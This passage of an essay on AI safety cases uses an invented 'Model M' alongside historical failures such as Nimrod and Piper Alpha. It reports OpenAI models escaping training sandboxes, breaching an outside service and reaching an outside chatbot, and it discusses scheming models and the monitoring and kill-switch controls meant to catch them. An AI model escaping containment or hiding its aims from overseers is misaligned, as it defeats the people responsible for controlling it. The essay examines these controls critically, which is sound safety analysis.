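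A better sandbox alone wouldn't repair the argument, because the revised case would still depend on a single barrier. OpenAI reached the same conclusion in its post of 18 November, which describes several layers of protection. For frontier training, the company now combines sandboxes with virtual machines, which separate the model's work from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to escape.

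OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its improved monitoring. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but engineers have an advantage when they build a system to catch an attack they already know about. The replay also couldn't show whether anyone would have acted on the alert.

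### From alert to shutdown

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a network configuration mistake to reach an outside chatbot. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically, as it was expected to, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

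So almost all the delay came after a person had seen the alert. Model M's developer made the same omission when it first wrote its entry on alarms, showing how quickly the alarms sounded but not how quickly staff responded.

The rule about unanswered alerts wouldn't necessarily have helped, because someone had answered this one. Help Net Security describes a stricter rule that OpenAI announced in August. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security breach is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is better because staff pause when they are unsure. But it probably covered the September run, which suggests that having a written rule wasn't enough.

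OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed training on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

In November, it introduced a system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the system. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that generates the model's output checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After someone orders a stop, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request.

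OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. This goes further than the September guidelines, which covered only reinforcement learning. The July escape happened during an evaluation, which a rule limited to training might not have covered.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something orders the stop. Control Room would have saved little time in September if staff had still spent two hours deciding. The Insider reports that the monitoring model can now give the order itself, which could remove that delay. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, or figures on how often Control Room has stopped jobs and how often the alerts were false. Without this information, it is hard to know how well the system works under pressure.

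In its November post, OpenAI describes three stages: research, use by its own staff and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including whenever its staff use them with tools. It says it has introduced safety cases, but that its decisions "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the board committee. It is unclear which decisions those bodies see.

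### Dynamic safety cases

The news in July made it clear that the sandbox assumption was false, but the failure of other assumptions is harder to notice. A 2024 proposal for "dynamic" safety cases would connect the argument to regular measurements so that a team notices these failures. The team links a claim to a safety indicator, such as the share of harmful requests that get past a filter, and sets the range in which the claim still holds. If the measurement leaves that range, software flags the claim and every claim that depends on it.

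Suppose the developer sends Model M's main filter 1,000 different harmful test requests each week. On average 10 get through, and the developer flags subclaim 3 if 20 or more do. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the requests are independent.

| Flag the claim at | False alarms if the filter is unchanged | Chance of a flag each week if twice as many requests get through |
|---|---|---|
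| 20 or more | About one in six years | 53% |
| 15 or more | About four a year | 90% |

With the higher trigger, the developer would notice the doubling after about two weeks on average. With the lower trigger, the developer would usually notice it in the first week, but thirty indicators set that way would produce about 130 false alarms a year, and staff would learn to ignore them. The team should therefore set each trigger according to how much harm a delay could do.

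A flag on subclaim 3 also flags the cyber claim and the top claim. Model M may still be safe, but nobody should keep relying on the case until someone has checked it.

Reviews on a fixed schedule are slower to catch faults. If a developer reviews its case every six months, the interval at which OpenAI considers updating its reports under EU rules, a fault that appears at a random time will go unreviewed for three months on average. By then the developer may have replaced the model.

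But indicators cover only what someone thought to measure. Every reading could be normal while a copy of Model M lent to a cloud computing company ran without the filter. A count of blocked connections wouldn't reveal an unknown route out of a sandbox. A team might also widen the acceptable range a little after each flag until the claim meant almost nothing. Developers should therefore use scheduled reviews as well as indicators. A review gives people time to look for missing hazards and to compare the current ranges with the original ones.

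### What reopens Model M's case

Model M's developer attaches this table to its release decision. The events and limits are invented.

| Event | Subclaim affected | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a copy of the weights outside the developer's own data centres | 1 | Shut down the copy if possible, and pause the release until security staff know who had access. |
| Staff take more than 30 minutes to cut off access in a drill | 2 | Switch off the most dangerous features until a repeat drill succeeds. |
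| At least 20 of the week's 1,000 test requests get past the filter | 3 | Switch off the most dangerous features while the team finds the cause. |
| A new tool lets Model M carry out one of the three industrial attacks it used to fail | 4 | Withhold the tool, and move the attack to subclaim 3. |
| Someone uses Model M for an attack that isn't on the list | 5 | Close the accounts involved, test the attack and look for similar ones. |
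| A manager plans to cut the monitoring team | 2, 3 and 5 | Reassess all three before making the cut. |
| The developer trains version 1.3 | All five | Write a new case before releasing it. |

The planned staff cut is easy to overlook because it doesn't change Model M. But three subclaims depend on the same team, and the person planning the cut may never have read the case. The developer should therefore send the table to the finance and personnel departments as well as its engineers.

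A problem with another model can also undermine the case. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks training teams to keep track of where they have used a model's output, such as in making training data or grading other models, in case that model later proves to be misaligned (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). Suppose Model M's developer learns that an older model rewarded cheating when it graded some of Model M's training. The developer would then have one less reason to trust Model M, even though Model M's behavior had not changed.

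A change of setting can have the same effect. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes during training, but IT之家 reports that its staff can later give models access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code. A claim that the model can't reach outsiders might therefore be true during training but become false once staff start using the model internally. The developer can reuse the test results, but it needs a new argument for why the model is safe with that access.

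Every pause also needs a rule for ending it. If the developer switches off a feature when 20 harmful requests get past Model M's filter, it shouldn't switch the feature back on as soon as the count falls to 19. It might first require an average of no more than 12 over four weeks and an explanation of what went wrong. For serious cases of misalignment, OpenAI's guidelines call for experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour, and for the company to publish its findings. Model M's developer should decide now who will judge whether such an explanation is good enough, because once a pause has begun, people waiting for the product could try to influence that choice.

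## How safety cases have failed and what they have achieved

Model M's developer has spent months writing a safety case, answering the reviewer and deciding what would reopen the case. Its engineers could have spent that time on safeguards, so it matters whether safety cases make systems safer. The best-documented example from an older industry is a safety case that failed.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

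On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet airliner, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War of 1982.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct in the lower fuselage. According to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, engineers had created the danger by fitting one hot duct in about 1969, adding another in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The bay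 where the fire started had no automatic fire suppression.

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

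The safety case listed the fire hazard from the hot duct as H73. But BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and didn't read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then classed H73 as "Tolerable".

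In November 2004, while this work was under way, a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". But most people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after flying for 30 years. Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but much of it came from younger aircraft that the air force used less heavily. It also included fuel leaks, which people had grown used to.

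The people responsible were also under pressure from cost cuts and constant reorganisation, which Haddon-Cave blamed for drawing attention away from safety. The ministry's logistics organisation aimed to cut its output costs by 20% over about five years, according to The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*.

He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss. Fuel near a hot duct in a bay with no fire suppression should cause concern even without hindsight, though investigators do have the advantage of knowing which hazard mattered.

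### What the review changed

Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general had gone wrong. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he repeated twelve criticisms from his review. He said consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they had never seen, partly to justify their invoices. The documents gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as designed rather than as they were. Auditors checked whether the process had been followed and ignored the substance of the documents.

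He proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases", a name meant to remind people that they were managing risk and shouldn't assume safety. Each aircraft type would have one short, readable risk case, written inside the armed forces with the help of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had taken part in the original safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

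Involving them would probably have helped more than moving the work in-house. In the speech, Haddon-Cave describes the Nimrod safety case as entirely outsourced, but according to his own review, the ministry's team classed H73 as tolerable. An in-house author who assumes the aircraft is safe can make the same mistake as a consultant.

In December 2009, the Defence Secretary told the House of Commons that the government would create a military aviation authority (UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*). The authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still refers to safety cases rather than "risk cases", the name Haddon-Cave proposed, though one chapter teaches the mistakes made with the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave also wanted to define a risk case simply as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", but the ministry still required a structured argument supported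 by evidence in its 2023 requirements. Keeping that requirement seems right, because the Nimrod team was too willing to give a one-line confirmation.

The manual also covers traps described by Tim Kelly of the University of York. One is the "apologetic" safety case, in which the author admits that something doesn't work as intended and then explains why that's fine. Model M's developer would have written one if it had said that its alarms miss failures in Portuguese but that this was acceptable because few customers write in Portuguese.

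### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

The explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in July 1988 killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators write a safety case for every installation, and regulations in 1992 required operators to get each one accepted by HSE. British waters haven't had a platform disaster on that scale since.

Going 35 years without such a disaster is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that safety cases were the reason. If, to use an invented rate, such disasters happened at random about once every 20 years under the old rules, the industry would have had a chance of e^(−35/20), or about 17%, of avoiding one for 35 years even if safety cases had achieved nothing.

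Responsibility for offshore safety also moved to HSE, and companies improved their equipment and emergency procedures. Some might have made these improvements without a safety case, because they had just seen what could happen. Smaller incidents such as gas leaks are common enough to count, but the count depends on how carefully companies report them and on the age of their platforms.

Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either. American regulators didn't require safety cases in the Gulf of Mexico, where the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, but the wells, companies and laws there also differed from those in the North Sea.

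Cullen later led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, which killed 31 people. The crash happened in 1999, five years after safety cases became compulsory on the railways. According to Haddon-Cave, Cullen heard that railway safety cases had become bureaucratic, that companies wrote them mainly to comply with the regulations, and that auditors "tended to chase paper trails". One former inspector said auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

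Senior executives at companies that had involved their own staff in their safety cases told the inquiry they were surprised by how valuable the employees' contributions were. A railway inspector said that, in his experience, safety cases written by consultants were completely ineffective.

Cullen's findings began to appear in 2001, the year work started on the Nimrod safety case. The ministry and its contractors then repeated most of the same mistakes.

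### What researchers have measured

Inquiries give a lopsided picture of safety cases because they happen only after accidents. If an engineer writing a safety case notices a dangerous pipe and moves it, the only trace may be a changed drawing. A fair assessment of the method would also have to count those successes.

Accidents are too rare to measure directly whether safety cases prevent them. A trial might have half of a large group of similar plants write safety cases. If that halved their rate of disasters, researchers would have to wait for about 70 disasters across both halves to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard 5% significance test.

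The effect of safety cases may be easier to measure for infusion pumps, because problems with them are common enough to count. But a fall in reports after the Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers for assurance cases could have several causes, because the agency was also pressing them to improve the pumps in other ways. For other kinds of healthcare, Sujan and colleagues' review of six industries describes how people use safety cases but doesn't establish whether patients are safer as a result.

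Researchers have therefore mostly studied the documents. William Greenwell and colleagues surveyed real safety arguments for logical fallacies and sorted those they found into a list that authors and reviewers can check against. The survey shows that professionals make reasoning mistakes in safety cases. They might make as many without writing one, but nobody could find those mistakes. To learn whether safety cases help, someone would have to compare similar teams working with and without them.

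It isn't obvious what would count as success for a safety case. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill wrote a report for NASA on what it means for assurance cases to "work". In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli and colleagues propose that researchers first establish what people need from a safety case, then explain how writing one is supposed to meet those needs, and only then measure whether it does.

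The chief executive needs to know whether to release Model M, and the engineers need to know which safeguard to fix first. A safety case could help the engineers a great deal and still mislead the chief executive. Researchers who asked only whether people found the safety case useful would miss this.

For now, the best evidence on whether safety cases work is the opinion of practitioners. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, but report that practitioners mostly think they are. These practitioners see near misses that never reach the public, so their opinion carries some weight, though it would carry more if their jobs didn't depend on the method.

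### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe, starting early enough to change the design. She developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, one of the methods that Goemans and colleagues suggest to AI developers.

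The tests of Model M's alarms show how much it can matter what an engineer is asked to do. An engineer asked to show that the alarms work might disable the filter 40 times in English and record 40 successes, while one asked to get a failure past the alarms would soon try another language.

Haddon-Cave makes a similar complaint about military safety cases, calling them "self-fulfilling prophesies". He also warns about Goal Structuring Notation, in which the author first writes the conclusion that the system is safe and then looks for support.

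Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one already includes the search Leveson wants. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects authors to give a balanced account of the risks and state potential weaknesses clearly, for instance in the summary. It warns that an unbalanced case can mislead the people who rely on it and hide the areas that need more work. Kelly and John McDermid suggest arguing that "the risks are controlled" instead of that "the system is safe". Other remedies, such as Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase and OpenAI's dissent report, assign the search to someone else.

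A search for danger also has to end, and someone then needs reasons to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. If they write down those reasons and the evidence for them, they have written a safety case.

The Nimrod example supports both sides. The assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" is a clear example of the confirmation bias that concerns Leveson. But BAE Systems was supposed to be looking for hazards, and it did list the one that mattered, H73. The failure came afterwards, when people stopped assessing the hazard, stopped reading about it and called it tolerable. Leveson's approach might have made them take H73 more seriously, but someone would still have had to read the reports.

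A fairly inexpensive experiment could test her objection. Researchers could plant ten hazards in the design of an imaginary system and give the design to 40 teams. Half would write a safety case, and half would look for ways the system could cause harm. The researchers would then count the hazards each team found. The result wouldn't show how people behave when a real contract depends on the answer, but it would be better evidence than one crash.

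### Greenblatt's doubts about AI

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that companies can produce convincing safety cases for the most dangerous AI systems, and thinks the attempt may make researchers reason worse.

He sets out the first in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, published in January 2025. It concerns AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all remote work. He suggests a possible standard: a company should keep the total existential risk it causes over its lifetime (roughly, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future) below 0.25%. If companies build such AI within four years, he thinks the chance that they will meet that standard is below 20%.

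One obstacle is security. Greenblatt thinks the developer would very likely have to protect the model's weights against the most determined operations by the world's most capable states. He expects that no company will manage this within four years, especially without crippling its own work.

The other is scheming, in which a model hides its aims and behaves well until it can act on them. Suppose all the tests come out well and researchers lower their estimate of the chance of scheming to 3%. Greenblatt puts the chance of getting evidence that good at only about 15%. Even with it, the developer would need further evidence that is about 13 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it isn't. That would cut the odds of danger from 3 to 97 to about 3 to 1,261, or 0.24%, which leaves almost none of the 0.25% for stolen weights or any other route to disaster.

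The further evidence might come from control measures, which are meant to keep even a scheming model from doing serious damage. Greenblatt sees about a 40% chance that developers can't use them to reduce the risk tenfold at an acceptable cost, and a 25% chance that they can't even reduce it fourfold. A fourfold reduction from 3% would leave a risk of about 0.75%, which is about three times the limit.

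These figures are one researcher's judgement, and he admits that estimates of scheming depend heavily on what people already believed. But the arithmetic shows how hard it is to meet a very low limit. A company might well have an 80% chance of being safe and still be unable to tell whether it is safe.

Greenblatt also doubts that a company would stop if it couldn't make its safety case, since it could no longer compete after a pause of several years. He wouldn't necessarily want a more responsible company to stop, because it could use its AI to reduce the risks created by others. But every company can think of itself as the responsible one, and he expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way. He thinks even a company that believed it was imposing a 5% existential risk every year would probably continue, though some might stop if they believed the risk was above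 50%.

Companies have done more since then than Greenblatt's more pessimistic remarks might suggest. OpenAI has held back a model, halted its most advanced training for 11 days and begun to require safety cases for research with AI agents. But Greenblatt was predicting what companies would do if safety required a pause of years, and an 11-day halt is little evidence of how they would act in that case.

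### Does writing a safety case make people reason worse?

Greenblatt's second objection is close to Leveson's. He worries that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects", because researchers would have to argue that a model is safe. He would rather they wrote risk reports and ran tests that could produce clear evidence of danger.

A reader on the Redwood Research blog replied that calling the document a risk report wouldn't change much, since researchers who avoid writing about alarming abilities in a safety case would probably avoid it in a risk report too. Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's complaint applies to safety cases written as a formality, but not to those built on managing risk throughout development.

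In a reply collected for *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer, lead author of the 2024 *Safety Cases* paper, says that thinking about safety cases has improved his reasoning and led him to a problem he might otherwise have ignored. A fault could be too rare to appear in tests but still appear among millions of users, and one faulty copy of a model might then persuade the other copies to turn against people. He still prefers risk reports for now because they take less work and companies are more likely to accept them.

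In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Sam Bowman says that his team planned to make three largely independent arguments in Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, which METR reviewed: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it wasn't inclined to, and that the company would catch it if it tried. None held up well enough. Without monitoring, the model could do "a lot of quite scary things". The team couldn't rule out rare lapses in its behaviour, and no leading developer had all the monitoring it would need.

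The team dropped its original plan to make three arguments and instead worked through nine specific routes to disaster, using a few dozen smaller claims. While doing this, it found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of those routes. The team would probably have kept the three arguments if writing the document had only encouraged it to defend its first idea.

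This is good evidence that the exercise can help, though it comes from one of the report's authors. The team called the document a risk report, partly because it didn't think its methods were rigorous enough for a safety case, so the example can't show which name leads to better reasoning. METR's reviewers still found mistakes that the team had missed.

The work took about six months, including conversations with hundreds of people, and the company published the 60-page report about five months after releasing the model. A safety case that comes after the release can improve only later decisions. Bowman expects later reports to be quicker.

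Greenblatt and his critics disagree more about who will act on the result than about how to reason. A developer's failure to complete its safety case is useful if someone can refuse the release, because it gives that person a reason to do so. If the release will go ahead regardless, a frank estimate of the danger is more useful to everyone else than an unfinished argument that the danger is small.

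### Telling a bad method from bad practice

Defenders of safety cases often treat Nimrod as a failure to follow the method. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites Haddon-Cave's finding to support the view that safety cases are crucial if used effectively. This reasoning can excuse any failure, because no disaster can count against the method if every safety case that precedes one is later judged not to have been a proper one.

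To avoid this, people have to decide before an accident what counts as following the method. If Model M caused severe harm in 2027 and investigators examined its safety case, their findings might support different conclusions.

| What investigators find | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The developer released Model M while a subclaim was unsupported. | The developer broke its own rule. |
| The list left out the route to harm because nobody asked the security staff. | The developer skipped a known step. |
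| The list left out the route although the team had used every recommended way of finding hazards. | The method can't find hazards of this kind. |
| The evidence was accurate and careful reviewers accepted the argument, but the argument was wrong. | The method doesn't expose this kind of mistake. |
| Most other developers' cases have the same fault. | The method is too hard to follow under normal pressures. |

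The last row matters most for Nimrod. Taken alone, the history of H73 shows people not doing their jobs, but Cullen had heard many of the same complaints about the railways, and Haddon-Cave found the same failings across military safety cases. If ordinary organisations keep misusing safety cases in the same way, the method should be judged partly by how well it works for them, and not only by how well careful organisations could use it. Doctors likewise judge a medicine partly by how well it works in patients who sometimes forget to take it.

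Alternatives to safety cases have to pass this test too. A rule requiring fire suppression wherever fuel could meet a hot pipe might have saved XV230, because an inspector could have checked the bay without reading four years of reports. But someone would have had to think of the rule first, and the same cuts and complacency could have delayed the repair. Writing the right rule in advance is even harder for a new kind of AI model.

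Before releasing Model M, its developer could ask the outside reviewer to state publicly whether the case follows the method and which steps are missing. If something later goes wrong, the developer can't claim that the case it relied on was never a proper safety case.

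## What happens when the standards are disputed

Suppose Model M's developer closes the gap in its argument about fast cyberattacks, and its outside reviewers accept the evidence. They estimate the yearly risk of severe harm from cyber misuse at 0.0002, with a 90% range from 0.00005 to 0.002. Everyone accepts this estimate, but they still can't agree whether Model M is safe enough to release.

### One estimate, five verdicts

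The table compares the estimate with several possible standards. All the figures are invented.

| Test | Figure for Model M | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Risk below 0.0004, judged by the central estimate | 0.0002 | Pass |
| Risk below 0.0004, judged by the average | About 0.00055 | Fail |
| Risk below 0.0004, judged by the top of the range | 0.002 | Fail |
| Risk below 0.0001, judged by the central estimate | 0.0002 | Fail |
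| Added risk below 0.00005, judged by the central estimates | 0.00002 | Pass |

The central estimate is a median, so the reviewers think the true risk is as likely to be above 0.0002 as below it. The average is higher because the risk could be many times the median. Its value depends on how the reviewers distribute probability across the possible risks. The table assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, stretched on the upper side to fit the range. On that assumption, there is a 31% chance that the risk exceeds the limit of 0.0004. The developer could truthfully announce that its central estimate was half the limit, and few readers would guess that the chance of exceeding the limit was 31%.

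The last row depends on what attackers would have used instead of Model M, which the developer didn't specify. The claim covers only harm that would probably not have happened "without Model M". If attackers would have had no comparable model, the risk is 0.0002. If they would have switched to models that are already public, the reviewers think 0.00018 of that risk would have remained, so Model M adds only 0.00002.

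There are four different disputes here. People who choose between 0.0004 and 0.0001 disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Those who choose between total and added risk disagree about what to measure. Those who choose between the median, the average and the top of the range disagree mostly about how much evidence is enough, because under a stricter choice the developer's uncertainty counts against it. Finally, people may disagree about who should pick the row.

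More documents mainly help with the dispute about evidence. Better tests might narrow the range until Model M passed even at the top of it, but they wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that 0.0004 is too high. A developer that hasn't worked out which dispute it is in could spend a year answering that person with test results.

### Why a case can't prove its own standard

The limit is a premise of Model M's case. If the evidence is good, the case shows that the risk is below 0.0004, but the test logs don't show that people should accept that level of risk. The developer chose a total limit of 0.001 and divided it to get that figure. If a regulator changed the limit to 0.0001, the verdict would change even if every document stayed the same.

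Facts can still count against a standard. Suppose a standard limits each developer's chance of causing a disaster to 0.001 a year, and 20 developers each stay just under that limit. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2% a year. Someone who had thought 0.001 sounded cautious might change their mind after seeing this, but only if they already think 2% is too much.

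Older disputes show what documents can do here. Of the three that follow, only Sweden's was mainly about whether the evidence was good enough.

### Yucca Mountain's 10,000 years

In 2001, the US Environmental Protection Agency set radiation limits for a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. For 10,000 years, a person living nearby was to receive no more than 15 millirem a year from the waste, about a twentieth of what an average American gets from natural sources.

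Congress had told the EPA in 1992 to follow the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. The academy reported in 1995 that there was no scientific basis for limiting the standard to 10,000 years. The greatest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years later, after the containers had failed, and the academy thought it feasible to assess the site for about a million years. The EPA kept the 10,000-year limit, partly because it considered later predictions too uncertain.

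In July 2004, in *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA*, a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year period because it wasn't "based upon and consistent with" the academy's findings. The decision depended on who had the authority to choose the period. The judges found that the agency had departed from the advice Congress told it to follow, and that it could have asked Congress to change the law. They didn't find that the repository was dangerous or that a million years was the right period.

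Settling the period reopened the question of how much risk was acceptable. In 2005 the EPA proposed a limit of 350 millirem for the years after the first 10,000, and in 2008 it set the limit at 100. That year, the Department of Energy submitted a licence application of more than 8,000 pages. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished their safety evaluation in January 2015. They found that the design met the long-term radiation limits, although the department still lacked some of the land and water rights it needed.

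By then, the Obama administration had tried to withdraw the application and the money had run out. Nevada had opposed the repository throughout, and nobody has built it. The regulator's technical staff concluded from the file that the design met the final standard, but the file couldn't show that Nevada should accept the waste.

### Sweden's copper canisters

SKB, the Swedish nuclear industry's waste company, applied in 2011 to bury spent fuel at Forsmark, in copper canisters surrounded by clay, about 500 metres down in the bedrock. The regulator's rules capped the most exposed people's annual risk of harm at one in a million. The main argument was over whether SKB's evidence showed that the copper would last.

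Two bodies examined the application under different laws and gave the government their opinions on the same day, 23 January 2018. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority recommended approval because it thought SKB could meet the requirements and resolve the remaining questions in later stages of licensing. The Land and Environment Court said the government should approve the repository only if SKB produced evidence of its long-term safety. The judges listed five uncertainties about how the canisters might corrode or become brittle, including whether copper corrodes in water without oxygen, as some researchers claimed.

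Both positions are reasonable. The regulator could accept the file with some questions still open because it will review the project again before construction and again before the first canister goes underground. The judges had to decide whether the activity was permissible at all, so they had more reason to want the answers first, and they found the same file insufficient.

More documents did help this time. SKB submitted further work on the canisters in 2019, and the authority kept to its recommendation. The government approved the repository in January 2022, the court issued the environmental permit in October 2024, and construction began in January 2025. The new evidence didn't remove every doubt, but Swedish law had also given one body, the government, the job of deciding whether the remaining doubts were small enough.

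AI developers can borrow only part of this. SKB had years to answer the court, and the repository could do no harm in the meantime, but a model that a company is already using internally could do harm during a similar wait. Approval in stages makes sense for Model M only if the early stages limit the damage from a mistaken approval.

### A standard that nobody would enforce

Under Standard 206, American law schools had to show their accreditor, a council within the American Bar Association, "by concrete action" that they were committed to diversity and inclusion. A school might document its recruitment visits, scholarships and support for students from underrepresented groups, and reviewers could judge whether it had done enough. As with the Higher Learning Commission's criteria, the accreditor was responsible for defending the standard that schools had to meet.

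The standard became difficult to defend after the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023, and the council began rewriting it. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration attacked diversity programmes. The council suspended enforcement in February, and a week later Attorney General Pam Bondi told it to repeal the standard. In May, the council extended the suspension to the end of August 2026.

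A school's file could establish whether the school had the programmes it described, but not whether the accreditor should require them or whether the requirement was lawful. The file might even have become a liability, since documents written to prove compliance could interest a Justice Department looking for illegal preferences. Political and legal changes between January and March meant that nobody was still asking the important question the file had answered, however strong its evidence.

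The dispute spread to the accreditor's own role in April 2025, when the Texas Supreme Court asked for comments on whether the state should keep requiring lawyers to have graduated from schools the council had approved. An accreditor's power depends on other people relying on its judgement, and a state can stop relying on it without showing that any of its standards are wrong.

### A test that could pass too much

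AI developers have disputes of all four kinds, often at once. For example, Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. METR disputed this test, objecting that research could speed up a great deal before it was fully automated.

That objection would apply even with perfect evidence about full automation. Suppose AI did 90% of the research work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace. Research would go ten times as fast, and the company could still truthfully report that AI hadn't fully automated it. METR recommended also reporting evidence that would give earlier warning of progress, though it didn't reject testing for full automation.

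Model M's developer could respond by adding a claim about speed, for example that AI has no more than doubled the pace of its research. That would be harder to measure than whether the model can replace an employee. But even a rough estimate of research speed is probably more useful here than a precise measurement that leaves out a tenfold acceleration.

### When the developer rewrites the policy

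The same month, Anthropic changed its own standard, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a serious argument for letting a company continue with inadequate safeguards because a rival is close behind. If one careful company stops and less careful companies carry on, the world may end up with the same dangerous models and less influence from the people who worried about them. The objection is that the amount of risk a company will accept then depends partly on its rivals. Under such a policy, Model M's developer could find its safeguards inadequate, learn that a competitor was close behind and continue anyway,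 even though its safety evidence had not improved.

A claim that a model complies with its developer's policy means little without the policy's date, because the policy can change. A developer that changes its rules should publish the old and new versions side by side and assess the model it is about to release against both. Readers could then see whether the model had become safer or the rules had become easier to meet.

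Even when a developer's promise doesn't depend on its rivals, the developer still decides when it has been met. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is ready.

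The blogger believes there was a delay because the company mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is a good reason to believe the delay happened, but investors' lawyers had no reason to check whether six weeks was long enough.

### Withdrawing a model without a published test

In mid-2026, the US government temporarily withdrew public access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears. A recent executive order had created a testing programme that it described as voluntary. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, argues that the programme was in practice compulsory licensing, and that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. The administration didn't seem to know either. At the government's request, OpenAI also released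 GPT-5.6 to only a small set of American companies.

No safety case could have made up for the lack of a test. Anthropic could have documented its safeguards in detail, but it would have had to guess which claim the documents needed to support. Officials also had no good way to approve access without a test. When access returned, an outsider would have had no published standard for judging whether the model was safer or the officials were less worried.

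Hyperdimensional accepts that the government's security concerns were legitimate. It objects that there was no standard, and doubts whether any future standard would be public, since part of the testing was classified. It also argues that delays are expensive, because developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on the market, and that developers learn how to build good safeguards only from large-scale use. The author says these aren't OpenAI's views, though OpenAI was one of the companies waiting.

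Wide use does reveal faults that tests miss, but it's better to find a fault that lets someone do irreversible harm among a few hundred vetted users. A government facing a new danger may have to act before it has written a rule. It could still say what worried it, when the withdrawal would lapse unless someone renewed it, and what evidence would end it sooner. A few sentences on those points would have let Anthropic start writing a case.

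### The proposals of November 2026

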